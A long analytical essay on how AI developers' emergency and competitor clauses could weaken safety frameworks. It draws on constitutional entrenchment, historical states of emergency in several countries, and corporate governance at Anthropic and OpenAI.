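Suppose a developer examines 1,000 situations, of which 20 are real emergencies. It correctly flags 90% of the real ones (18) and wrongly flags 10% of the other 980 (98). The developer therefore declares 116 emergencies, of which 18, or about 16%, are real.

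Now suppose a second, equally accurate body checks every flagged case, and its errors are independent of the first body's. It confirms 90% of the 18 real emergencies and 10% of the 98 false alarms, so about 62% of the declared emergencies are real. The table shows this case and two variations, with averages per 1,000 situations.

| Process | Real emergencies declared | False alarms declared | Share real | Real emergencies missed |
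|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 18 | 98 | 16% | 2 |
| Second check, fully independent | 16.2 | 9.8 | 62% | 3.8 |
| Second check that approves half of the false alarms | 16.2 | 49 | 25% | 3.8 |
| One check with a stricter definition that cuts wrong flags from 10% to 1% | 18 | 9.8 | 65% | 2 |

In this example, a stricter definition does slightly better than a second check, but only on the assumption that it still catches 90% of real emergencies. In practice, a stricter definition would probably miss more of them.

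The second check also nearly doubles the number of real emergencies missed. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what is at stake. With one check, there are about 5.4 false alarms for every real emergency, so loosening safeguards does net good only if it does at least 5.4 times as much good in a real emergency as harm in a false one. With two independent checks, the figure falls to 0.6. If hospitals are under attack, people could die if the emergency is missed, so the second check has to be very fast. If the claim concerns a reckless rival, a miss usually does the public little harm, because lowering the safeguards would rarely have helped.

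The improvement depends on the second body having its own information. A board that reads only the chief executive's briefing tends to repeat the chief executive's mistakes, as in the third row of the table. Trustees have the same problem if only the company's staff can tell them what the rival's model can do.

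## Can a developer bind its future self?

A strict test for declaring an emergency is of little use if the developer can delete the test first. Drafters of constitutions try to prevent the same problem by entrenchment, which makes some rules harder to change than others. A developer can borrow most of their methods, but it has to decide who will enforce its commitments.

### Ways to entrench a rule

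The most familiar method is to require a supermajority. In Germany, a constitutional amendment requires the support of two-thirds of the members of the lower house and two-thirds of the votes in the upper house, so a government with a narrow majority needs some of its opponents to agree.

Other countries rely on delay. Sweden's parliament must pass an amendment twice, in the same words, with a general election in between. This gives people time to reject a change that only made sense in a panic. Finland has a similar rule, but if five-sixths of the votes cast in parliament declare an amendment urgent, parliament can pass it immediately by two-thirds. A developer could copy this by delaying most changes to its commitments and allowing an immediate one only if nearly every director agreed.

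A constitution can also require the consent of people outside the legislature. In Denmark, voters must approve an amendment in a referendum, by a majority of those voting and at least 40% of the electorate. A few constitutional rules cannot be amended at all.

Making a safety framework hard to amend can make it less likely to last. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that constitutions which are easier to amend tend to last longer, because people who cannot adjust a constitution eventually replace it. A developer that cannot amend an unworkable framework could likewise scrap it and publish another under a new name.

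### Germany's unamendable rules

The Weimar constitution required a two-thirds majority for amendments. In March 1933 Hitler's government won that majority for the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet pass laws that departed from the constitution. The Nazis had already arrested many Communist deputies or driven them into hiding. Earlier parliaments had also used two-thirds majorities to pass laws that contradicted the constitution without changing its text, so a reader of the text could not tell which parts still applied.

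Article 79 of Germany's 1949 Basic Law deals with both problems. Parliament can amend the Basic Law only by expressly changing its text. Under Article 79(3), no majority can abolish certain principles, including human dignity, democracy, the rule of law and the division of the country into states.

In 1968 parliament added rules for a "state of defence", which applies when an enemy is attacking Germany or about to attack. If parliament cannot meet, a Joint Committee of 48 members from both houses can take its place, but it may not amend the Basic Law or suspend any part of it. Article 115g forbids anyone to impair the work of the Federal Constitutional Court or its judges. The committee can change the statute that governs the court only if the court agrees that the change is necessary for the court to keep functioning. Judges whose terms run out during the emergency stay in office until six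 months after it ends.

Germany has never declared a state of defence, so these protections are untested. Article 79(3) has been less absolute in practice than it looks. Another 1968 amendment let the intelligence services tap people's phones without telling them, and replaced court review with review by a body that parliament appoints. The Constitutional Court upheld it in 1970 by five votes to three, over the objection that it violated the rule of law. Even an unamendable rule has to be interpreted by someone. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer both interprets the safety framework and helps propose changes to it.

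Article 115g protects the people who check the use of emergency powers. It is the easier rule for a developer to adopt, because it doesn't require anyone to predict which safeguards will still make sense in five years. A developer could promise that no suspension will affect the membership of its oversight body or the information that body receives.

### Bans on amendment during an emergency

Spain, Portugal, Brazil and Poland prohibit constitutional amendments during an emergency. Poland also bars changes to its election laws and its statute on emergency measures, so a government cannot widen its emergency powers while it is using them.

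Hungary had no ban on amending its constitution during an emergency. In May 2022, during an emergency over the pandemic, parliament amended the constitution so that a war in a neighbouring country could also justify declaring an emergency. The government declared a new emergency over the war in Ukraine the same day.

Brazil's experience is less encouraging for supporters of these bans. In February 2018 President Michel Temer put the federal government in charge of public security in the state of Rio de Janeiro, which automatically blocked all constitutional amendments, including his own pension reform. Temer said he would lift the measure long enough to hold the vote if he had enough support to pass the reform. He never did, and the reform stalled. But a leader who can end an emergency and declare it again a few days later can get around the ban.

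### Ulysses and his crew

*Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), by the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster, explains why anyone would want to be bound. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He tells his crew to plug their ears, tie him to the mast, and ignore any later order to untie him.

Elster calls binding one's future self "precommitment" and defines it narrowly. A person must make one decision now to make a particular later decision more likely. The first decision must be easier to carry out than the later one would have been on its own. It must also start a process in the outside world, so a private resolution to behave well does not count. By this definition, a chief executive who writes a safety rule and can also delete it has only made a resolution.

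In *Ulysses Unbound*, published in 2000, Elster withdrew much of the comparison between individuals and societies. People who write constitutions often want to bind others, such as a rival party that may win the next election. They are not always calmer than their successors, since many constitutions follow a war or a revolution. A society also has no equivalent of the crew that kept Ulysses tied to the mast, because if everyone with power wants to break the constitution, there is normally nobody outside the society to stop them.

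The first of these doubts applies to AI companies too, since founders who entrench their own control mainly bind their investors. But a company also has courts, state officials and business partners outside it who can hold it to its commitments. If a developer gives these outsiders some power, it is more like Ulysses in this respect than a country is.

### When the later self knows more

A developer writing a framework knows much less about the models it will have in two years than Ulysses knew about the Sirens, so it is fair to ask why its guesses should bind people who later have better information.

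Thomas Jefferson made a general version of this objection in a 1789 letter to James Madison. He thought the earth belongs to the living, and he used mortality tables to calculate that every law should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that a government revised so often would be too changeable to keep people's respect.

Knowledge about AI goes out of date much faster. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. If it had entrenched a list of tests in 2023, its staff might now be running obsolete ones.

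The objection is strong against fixed technical rules but weaker against rules on who decides and how quickly. A developer can require 60 days' notice before loosening a model's safeguards without knowing what the model will be able to do. The executives who know most about a finished model also tend to be the most tempted to weaken the rules, because they have a launch date and a rival to beat. If they have learned something that justifies a weaker rule, they can explain it to someone who doesn't share their incentives, and except in a real emergency, the explanation will usually be just as good two months later.

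### Charters and public benefit status

A company's charter is harder for managers to change than its policies. In Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, the board must propose a charter amendment and shareholders must approve it. A private company can do this within days if a few large shareholders agree in writing. A listed company usually has to call a shareholder meeting, which takes weeks.

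A developer could therefore write into its charter that nobody may loosen its safety framework without an outside body's consent. But the charter restrains only people who don't control the votes. Anthropic became a listed company on November 19, 2026 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Its seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. This share disappears only after the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Until then, public shareholders generally cannot change the outcome of a vote. But if a majority of the founders can't agree how to vote, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's.

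Both companies are public benefit corporations. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* fairly describes this status as giving the board "legal latitude". The status protects directors who sacrifice profit for safety, but it hardly stops directors who do the opposite, because they can say that they weighed all these interests and decided to launch.

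Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over how a public benefit corporation balances profit against its public purpose. At a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A member of the public harmed by a model could not sue on this basis. Since 2020, shareholders have been able to give up public benefit status by an ordinary majority vote, unless the charter requires more. A company can also change its stated purpose. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's 2021 charter promised to develop AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", and that later versions replaced this with humanity's long-term benefit.

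### Directors and their successors

A board might instead pass a resolution that nobody may amend the framework for a year. But the same directors could repeal it at their next meeting, and a Delaware court might not enforce it against new directors.

In 1998 the Delaware Supreme Court considered a similar device in *Quickturn Design Systems v. Shapiro*. While resisting a takeover, Quickturn's directors had adopted a rule that would have stopped a newly elected board from dropping one of the company's main defences during its first six months. The court struck the rule down because Delaware law gives each board full power to manage the company, and it held that any limit on that power has to be in the charter.

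Since 2024, Delaware has also let a company promise a shareholder that it will not take certain actions without someone's approval. Anthropic's Trust is a shareholder, so the company could apparently sign a contract with the Trust that required the trustees' consent before it loosened the framework. Only the company and the Trust together could cancel the contract, and a court could enforce it until they did.

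### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

At present the Trust influences the framework mostly through its power to elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). To block an amendment, they would have to replace enough directors before the vote, or replace them afterwards and hope the new directors reversed it.

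A vacancy can weaken even this. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the Trust's four seats on the seven-member board was empty in early October, and that the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties. If the Trust's three directors had opposed loosening the framework and the other three had supported it, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have decided the matter unless he had a conflict of interest.

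The Trust is harder to change than the framework, though it is unclear how much harder. The 2024 charter quoted in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* required 75% of the directors to approve any change to the Trust's provisions. On a five-member board that meant four directors, so once the Trust had filled its three seats, at least two of the directors it chose would have had to agree. Shareholders also had to approve, which from November 2025 required 85% of the votes or large majorities within several separate groups.

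Anthropic has rewritten its charter since then. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked shareholders to approve the founders' special share before the listing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees have their own class of shares, which vote only on certain matters. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders need the employees' support to overrule the Trust. That is a real constraint, but perhaps a weak one in a crisis that threatens the company and the value of everyone's shares. As of October, the agreement that governs the Trust was still unpublished, and loops suspected that it contained another way for shareholders to dissolve the Trust.

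### The OpenAI Foundation and the state attorneys general

OpenAI has given public officials some power to hold it to its commitments. Because it began as a charity, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. They accepted the plan in October 2025, on conditions. The OpenAI Foundation, as the charity is now called, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require new safeguards or halt a release.

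In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) had already described the committee as able to delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. A company can abolish a committee it created voluntarily, but OpenAI would now have to persuade two state governments to release it from its undertakings. They took about a year to review the original plan, so OpenAI could not expect a quick answer in an emergency. But both attorneys general are elected, and a successor who cared more about keeping AI companies in the state might be more willing to agree.

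The Foundation is also less separate from the company than it sounds. In October 2025, all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board. The published conditions mostly specify who makes safety decisions, and they leave OpenAI free to rewrite the Preparedness Framework.

### Contracts

A developer can also promise safeguards to a customer, a lender or an investor. The other party can sue if the developer breaks the promise, and a lender could demand repayment. In 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel must verify any claim by OpenAI to have built artificial general intelligence. A developer could let a similar panel decide whether an emergency exists.

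The two parties to a contract can change it as soon as both sign an amendment, possibly within hours. A safety promise in a contract therefore depends on the other party wanting it kept. A hospital that relies on a model might insist on the developer's security measures, but a customer who finds the filters annoying will gladly waive them, and an investor may want the early launch as much as the chief executive does. Even a party that objects may be able to recover only its own losses, which could be small compared with the harm to everyone else.

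### How developers amend their frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI have used hardly any of these tools to protect the text of their frameworks.

| Document | Who decides on a change | Role of others | When the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Trust gives its views | On or before the day the change takes effect |
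| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Chief executive or a person the chief executive names | Safety Advisory Group recommends; board may reverse | No deadline |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Not named; the legal department runs the process | Foundation's safety committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary see material changes "for oversight" | Within 30 days after a material change |

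Anthropic's rule is stronger than the other company's, because changing the policy requires a board vote and the public can read the new text by the day it takes effect. But Anthropic could propose, approve and publish a change on the same day. The Trust has less say over the policy itself than over some details of carrying it out. Anthropic needs the trustees' approval to choose an outside reviewer for a Risk Report, but only has to consult them before rewriting the whole policy.

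Anthropic's board has to act for a change to be made, whereas OpenAI's has to act to stop one. A director who is unsure, or who hears about a change late, therefore makes it more likely to go through at OpenAI, and less likely at Anthropic. Even for OpenAI's legally required Frontier Governance Framework, the directors who see material changes have no stated power to approve them. Legal penalties for breaking a framework deter a company less if it can loosen the framework first.

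A notice period would be the simplest improvement, but it would conflict with how often these companies revise their policies. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in 2026, about 34 days apart on average. With 60 days' notice, it would have announced some versions before the previous ones took effect. It could avoid this by applying the delay only to changes that loosen a safeguard.

### Freezing the framework in an emergency

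A developer could also ban amendments to its framework during an emergency it has declared, as Spain and Brazil do with their constitutions. The chief executive would then have to use the emergency clause and could not ask the board to delete the safeguard instead.

A complete ban on revising safety commitments during an emergency would go too far. OpenAI presented its decision to rewrite the Preparedness Framework after the Hugging Face breach as part of a broader tightening of its standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Forcing it to keep the old text until the crisis was over would have made the public no safer. The ban should therefore cover only changes that loosen a safeguard. Some revisions both tighten and loosen, for example by adding monitoring while removing a duty to pause, and a chief executive would be tempted to call such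 a package a tightening. The developer could keep every existing safeguard as a minimum and allow only additions until the emergency ended.

The ban would also have to forbid its own repeal, or the board could repeal it and then amend the framework. German lawyers have argued about the same gap in Article 79(3), which does not list itself among the things parliament may not change. A developer could close the gap by putting the ban in its charter or in a contract with an independent shareholder.

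A harder problem is that the ban would apply only if the developer declared an emergency. A chief executive who wanted to weaken a rule would therefore have a reason to call the change a routine update instead. So a delay that always applies is probably more useful than a ban that applies only in declared emergencies. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be at the Critical level. If OpenAI had been required to give 60 days' notice before loosening any rule, no amendment proposed in those 27 days could have taken effect before the release, whether or not OpenAI had declared an emergency.

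## How do temporary exceptions become permanent?

A delay on amendments stops a developer from rewriting its rules in a panic, but it doesn't stop the developer from properly adopting an exception and then never ending it. Governments have often kept emergency powers long after the crisis that justified them, and they have done so in several ways.

### Routine renewal

The simplest way is to keep extending the emergency. Egypt declared a state of emergency after President Anwar Sadat was assassinated in October 1981, and it lasted until May 31, 2012. Under Sadat's successor, Hosni Mubarak, parliament kept renewing it, the last time in May 2010 for two years.

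The Emergency Law let the interior ministry detain people indefinitely without charge. Just before the law lapsed, Human Rights Watch (2012) and Alkarama, another human rights group, knew of 188 people still detained under it. Police had arrested one of them, 55-year-old Gamal Amin, for possessing beer, which was not a crime. A prosecutor ordered his release the same day, but six days later the ministry issued an emergency detention order and kept him in prison.

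Egypt's government had promised to use the emergency law more narrowly. SBS reported that the 2010 renewal covered only terrorism and drug crimes, and that the generals who replaced Mubarak first extended the law to strikes. In January 2012 they limited it to "thuggery". Human Rights Watch thought such limits were meaningless because the ministry did not have to show a judge any evidence that a detainee belonged in the category.

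Israel has been in a state of emergency since 1948. A 1992 law limits each declaration to a year but allows the Knesset, Israel's parliament, to issue a new one, and The Jerusalem Post's *High Court upholds state of emergency* reports that the Knesset did so every year. In 1999, during a fairly calm period, a civil rights group asked the Supreme Court to end the emergency. The court held twelve hearings and dismissed the petition in May 2012.

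Israel's case is harder to judge than Egypt's because the danger was real. In *Association for Civil Rights in Israel v. The Knesset*, Supreme Court Justice Elyakim Rubinstein pointed to the wars and attacks that had occurred while the petition was pending, but he found no justification for using the emergency in matters that called for ordinary legislation. According to The Media Line, the government was still using emergency rules more than 60 years after the first declaration to supervise sales of car air conditioners, diamonds and ice cream. Each renewal kept these rules in force along with the ones against terrorism.

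### Absorption into ordinary law

A government can also end an emergency and keep its powers by writing them into permanent law. France declared an emergency in November 2015, after attacks in Paris killed 130 people. The emergency allowed officials to search homes and order house arrests without asking a judge first. They used these powers mainly against suspected Islamist extremists, but also put about two dozen climate activists under house arrest during a UN climate conference.

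Parliament extended the emergency six times. It ended on November 1, 2017, two days after President Emmanuel Macron signed a security law that put milder versions of its main powers into ordinary law. Officials now needed a judge's permission to search a home, and they could restrict a suspect to a municipality but no longer to a house. They could use these powers only to prevent terrorism. Parliament had set the powers to expire at the end of 2020, but it extended them and then made them permanent in July 2021.

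Britain took 26 years to replace its temporary terrorism powers with permanent ones. In November 1974, eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. Police could hold a suspect for up to seven days without charge, and ministers could ban people from Great Britain. The home secretary, Roy Jenkins, called the powers "draconian". Parliament repeatedly renewed and re-enacted them until the Terrorism Act 2000 replaced them. The permanent powers covered every kind of terrorism, not just the conflict in Northern Ireland, which the 1998 peace agreement had largely ended.

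Making an emergency measure part of permanent law has some advantages over repeatedly renewing it. When Britain did this, it dropped the bans on entering Great Britain and let judges, instead of ministers, decide whether to hold a suspect beyond the first 48 hours. But legislators who replace an emergency measure tend to compare the new law with that measure instead of with the law before the crisis, which makes the new law look moderate.

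Turkey made emergency powers a permanent part of its constitution. After a failed coup in 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan ruled under a state of emergency for two years. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective*, a 2026 study of five countries, describes how Turkey adopted a presidential system during that time with little public debate. Erdoğan has used the new constitution to govern by decree since 2018, so he no longer needs a state of emergency to do so.

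### Precedent

Even if a government gives up a power completely, its successors may find it easier to claim it again. In March 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States to stop a panic. He relied on a 1917 law about trading with the enemy, although the country was at peace. Congress approved his action three days later and extended the law to peacetime emergencies. Government lawyers later used the same law to defend a tax that President Richard Nixon put on imports in 1971.

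Trump's lawyers cited the Nixon case to defend his emergency tariffs, which rested on a successor to the law at issue in that case. They lost, so precedent isn't always enough, but it had helped presidents for most of a century.

Emergency powers can set a dangerous precedent even when they are justified. In the New Statesman (2021), the legal scholar Alan Greene accepted the strong human rights reasons for emergency powers in the pandemic, but he worried that an unpopular government facing an economic crisis and social unrest would be tempted to abuse such powers.

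According to the Israel Democracy Institute, Hungary has been under successive and sometimes overlapping states of emergency since 2015, first over migration, then Covid-19, and then the war in Ukraine. The government often gained powers that had nothing to do with the crisis.

### A changed sense of what is normal

Once people get used to emergency measures, they judge new measures against them. Britain's limit on holding terrorism suspects without charge is an example. The limit was seven days under the 1974 Prevention of Terrorism Act, which Home Secretary Roy Jenkins called draconian. Parliament doubled it to 14 days in 2003. After the London bombings of 2005, the government asked for 90 days and got 28. In 2011 a new government let the limit fall back to 14 days, still twice the 1974 limit, and presented this as a restoration of civil liberties.

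The reduction also shows that habits can weaken. But IGCC, a University of California research institute, warns in *Climate disasters are putting democracies to the test* that emergency measures create habits of limiting freedom in times of crisis. When Egypt's emergency lapsed, Human Rights First (2012) cautioned that it was too early to say that a legal culture in which national security always came first had ended. Egypt declared another emergency in April 2017 and kept it until October 2021.

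Temporary exceptions can become permanent when people gradually come to find them acceptable. This is difficult to block because it doesn't require a formal decision that someone could reject, as a parliament can when asked to renew an emergency.

### Organisations that depend on the power

Emergency powers also change the organisations that use them. Rachid Mesli, Alkarama's legal director, said Mubarak's police had used the emergency law as a "shortcut". A police force that can detain people without evidence has little reason to get better at finding evidence. After 30 years, its commanders may believe they can't do without the power.

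Egypt's special security courts could keep operating after the emergency that created them ended, because the law let them finish their trials. In March 2012 the ruling generals appointed judges to these courts for a year, although the emergency was due to expire in two months.

Israel's legal system came to depend on the emergency. Adalah's *Basic Law* reports that dozens of laws and orders apply only while it continues. One lets ministers order striking workers in essential services back to work, and others have dealt with matters as ordinary as youth employment. The Israel Democracy Institute explains that during the Supreme Court case, the government and the Knesset treated these laws as the only reason to keep the declaration. They began replacing the laws one at a time and had not finished after more than a decade. Even the civil rights group that wanted the emergency to end asked the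 court to allow six months to prepare.

### Higgs and the ratchet

The American economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that crises work like a ratchet. Government grows quickly in a war or depression and shrinks afterwards, but not to its earlier size. Higgs explains in *Government Growth* that some wartime powers survive in statutes and court rulings. New York City's rent controls, for instance, date from the Second World War. Crises also change people's beliefs. Many Americans who opposed big government in 1930 had accepted it by 1945.

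Higgs supports his account with figures for government spending as a percentage of the economy, some of which appear below.

| Country | 1913 | 1920 | 1937 | 1960 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 12.7 | 26.2 | 30.0 | 32.2 | 43.0 |
| United States | 7.5 | 12.1 | 19.7 | 27.0 | 32.4 |
| Japan | 8.3 | 14.8 | 25.4 | 17.5 | 35.9 |
| Sweden | 10.4 | 10.9 | 16.5 | 31.0 | 64.1 |

The British figures fit the thesis well. Spending doubled across the First World War and never returned to its old level, while spending in Sweden, which stayed out of the war, hardly changed between 1913 and 1920. But Sweden also stayed out of the Second World War and ended the century with by far the largest government of the four. Japan's government was smaller in 1960 than in 1937, despite a catastrophic war in between. Crises seem to affect when governments grow more than how large they eventually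 become. Higgs also attributes their growth to industrialisation, the growth of cities and the spread of democracy. Spending is also an imperfect measure here, because a government can detain people without trial cheaply.

*Accommodating emergencies*, a 2003 article by Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, makes several objections to the ratchet theory as applied to constitutional rights. The theory lacks a mechanism that lets emergency powers grow but stops them from shrinking. It also assumes that people agree to these powers without foreseeing that they will last. Long-term changes in technology and population may explain the growth of executive power, and individual rights have expanded over the same period.

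Governments have given up many emergency powers. The United States restored the right to challenge detention in court after the Civil War, and closed its internment camps and ended rationing after the Second World War. Higgs agrees that governments reversed much of their wartime expansion.

Tushnet (2004), in *Issues of Method in Analyzing the Policy Response to Emergencies*, points out that an emergency can let politicians pass measures they already wanted. Posner and Vermeule (2004), in *Emergencies and Political Change*, reply that permanent changes can be good. Emancipation came out of the Civil War, and social security out of the Great Depression. Vermeule (2008) accepts that executives usually gain authority in an emergency, but asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them.

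These are good arguments against the idea that emergency powers always last, but they are less convincing where the people who gain from a power also decide whether to keep it. In Egypt the police benefited from the Emergency Law and the president controlled its renewal, while the detainees had almost no influence. This is the kind of mechanism Posner and Vermeule say is missing, although not every country will have it.

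### Do emergencies cause democratic decline?

If leaders use emergencies to gain lasting power, democracies should be more likely to erode during them. Lührmann and Rooney tested this in *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), using data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so a normal yearly risk of 4%, for example, would rise to 7% in an emergency.

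Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) describes Lührmann and Rooney's method and reports an earlier estimate of 59%. They measured democracy with data from the V-Dem Institute, which relies on the judgments of more than 3,000 experts on individual countries. The data showed 54 cases in which a democracy had eroded substantially or broken down. Lührmann and Rooney combined the V-Dem data with two datasets on declared emergencies and accounted for other influences, such as economic development and inequality. They also found that 86% of the declines that coincided with an emergency ended in the collapse of democracy. That figure is hard to interpret without the equivalent figure for declines that didn't coincide with an emergency.

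The main difficulty is that emergencies and democratic decline could occur together for three reasons. Emergency powers may let a leader weaken courts and opponents who would otherwise have stopped him. A leader who already intends to weaken them may declare an emergency to make this easier. Or a crisis such as a civil conflict may cause both the emergency and the decline. Statistical controls for wealth and inequality can't separate these explanations, because they don't measure what the leader intended.

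Turkey fits the first two. Erdoğan's government had been tightening its control over the courts and the media for years before the coup attempt, so the emergency did not start the decline. But it let the government move much faster. During the emergency, the government jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs.

Researchers can avoid this problem by studying natural disasters, which leaders cannot arrange. *Climate Change, Political Conflict, and Democratic Resilience* (Beacham, Hafner-Burton and Schneider, 2024) examined floods, storms, droughts, wildfires and landslides in 97 democracies between 1970 and 2021. It counted a democracy as backsliding if its score on V-Dem's 0-to-1 scale fell by at least 0.1 over an episode. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of disasters over three years raised the odds of backsliding by almost half.

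Part of this effect came from prolonged states of emergency, and part from protest and repression. Disasters had no clear effect in high-income countries. Because governments didn't control the disasters, these findings are better evidence that emergencies contribute to decline. They aren't conclusive, though, because governments still decided whether to declare an emergency afterwards. A government that chose to prolong an emergency might have repressed its opponents without one.

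The reason for the emergency also matters. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* studied established democracies from 1973 to 2018 and found that emergencies declared over man-made domestic events were linked to democratic decline, while those declared over natural disasters were not. This difference suggests that a declaration alone is not enough to damage a democracy. Abuse was also less likely where courts and the opposition could resist it.

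The Israel Democracy Institute also found a clear link between emergencies and faster democratic decline, but it studied only countries where democracy had already declined substantially. Its findings can therefore explain how leaders use emergencies, but not how often emergencies end badly. Its most encouraging case is South Korea, where President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law in December 2024. Crowds and parliamentary staff helped stop him the same night, and he later lost office.

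### After the pandemic

The Covid-19 pandemic was a large test of whether governments would give back emergency powers. In the spring of 2020, 99 governments declared states of emergency. V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding*, published in the pandemic's first months, rated 48 countries at high risk of democratic decline and warned that leaders often keep emergency provisions after a situation improves.

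Many governments ended their Covid-19 emergencies, though not always quickly. Spain's state of alarm ended in May 2021 and Japan's last emergency in September 2021. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired in March 2022, and France ended its special health regime that summer. The United States ended its two main federal declarations in April and May 2023.

Some measures did become permanent. Britain expanded the use of video links in court hearings so that trials could continue during lockdowns, and in 2022 Parliament wrote the expansion into ordinary law. The change may have harmed some defendants, but it did not move Britain toward dictatorship, which supports Posner and Vermeule's point that a lasting change need not be a bad one. In Hungary, by contrast, the government continued to rule by decree under the emergency it declared over the war in Ukraine.

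The difference probably has a lot to do with whom the restrictions hurt. Lockdowns were expensive and unpleasant for almost everyone, including voters and businesses, so governments that depend on them faced strong pressure to end the lockdowns. The power to rule by decree does a prime minister no harm, and most voters may barely notice it.

### Which routes could a company follow?

A temporary exception at an AI developer could become permanent by any of these five routes. The developer may not need to renew it. OpenAI's competitor clause has no end date, whereas Mubarak had to ask parliament to renew Egypt's state of emergency every few years.

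A company can also absorb temporary exceptions into its ordinary rules more easily than a state can. France needed a new statute to do this, which its parliament debated in public, whereas a developer can amend its own policy.

One exception could lead to others, both within a company and at its competitors. If nothing goes wrong after an executive sets aside a safeguard, the executive can cite that the next time, even if it was luck. A competitor could also cite the first company's weaker safeguards as a reason to lower its own. States copy each other's emergency laws too, but they rarely have a rule that allows an exception because another country has lower standards.

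It would be harder to notice if people came to see the emergency standard as normal. Suppose a developer usually requires a model to refuse 90% of dangerous requests but accepts 80% in an emergency. If the next model refuses 82%, the team can honestly report an improvement. Employees who joined after the emergency may never have worked under the 90% standard, and at a fast-growing company they could soon be the majority.

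Temporary exceptions probably become permanent mainly because people come to depend on them. Once a developer has sold a less restricted model, customers build products on it and the finance department includes the revenue in its forecasts. Product teams plan around a shorter testing schedule, and engineers find other uses for the computing power that monitoring used to take. Restoring the safeguard would then disappoint customers and delay launches, problems that nobody had to consider before the exception.

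The company that profits from looser safeguards also decides whether to restore them, which supplies the mechanism that Posner and Vermeule could not find in the ratchet theory. A company has no real equivalent of an opposition party that might promise to repeal a state's emergency law. But a developer can restore many safeguards without passing a law, and it has good reason to do so if it fears lawsuits or a public disaster. The ratchet is therefore likely to be weakest for safeguards whose failure would quickly hurt the company.

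### What a developer can't take back

If a developer releases a model's weights during an emergency, it can't stop people from using them when the emergency ends. Anyone with a copy can make another, run it without the developer's monitoring, and retrain it to remove its refusals. States rarely face this problem, because a government can release its detainees and stop searching homes, although it can't undo the harm it has done.

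Restricting a release of model weights to trusted people may not contain them for long. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. The risk grows quickly with the number of recipients. If a developer gave weights to 200 organisations during a cyberattack, and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Ending the exception on a set date would not remove leaked copies from circulation.

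A developer keeps more control if customers use the model on the developer's servers. It can then end access within hours, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its two best models in June 2026. But customers keep whatever the model has already given them, including any working cyberattack or instructions for making a weapon. Competitors may also have used its answers to train their own models.

Customers can make it hard to withdraw an AI system, even when doing so is technically simple. In August 2025 OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Users complained so strongly that the company restored the model for paying customers within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. Those users mostly missed the model's personality. A hospital or an army that had reorganised its work around an emergency capability would have a much stronger case for keeping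 it.

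## Have AI safety exceptions already become permanent?

No frontier developer appears to have publicly invoked an emergency clause or a competitor clause, so the industry has no close equivalent of Egypt's 31-year emergency. But developers have loosened some commitments in other ways. Anthropic's record is the easiest to follow, because the company has revised its policy eight times since 2023 and keeps the old versions online.

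### From the 2023 promise to the 2024 footnote

In its original policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause training or delay a release whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its safeguards. It expected its security and testing requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints", and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It could lower a model's safety level if society's defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find, but in a footnote it ruled out using other companies' dangerous language models as a justification.

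Anthropic reversed that position in version 2.0, in October 2024. It said in a new footnote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and this posed "a serious risk for the world". If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. It attached the footnote to its rules on policy changes, which suggests that it would have lowered the safeguards by amending the policy, with the board's approval.

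Anthropic also removed the emergency clause and the promise about finances. Its changelog describes the changes Anthropic considered most notable, but omits both removals and the new footnote. Readers had to compare the two documents to find them.

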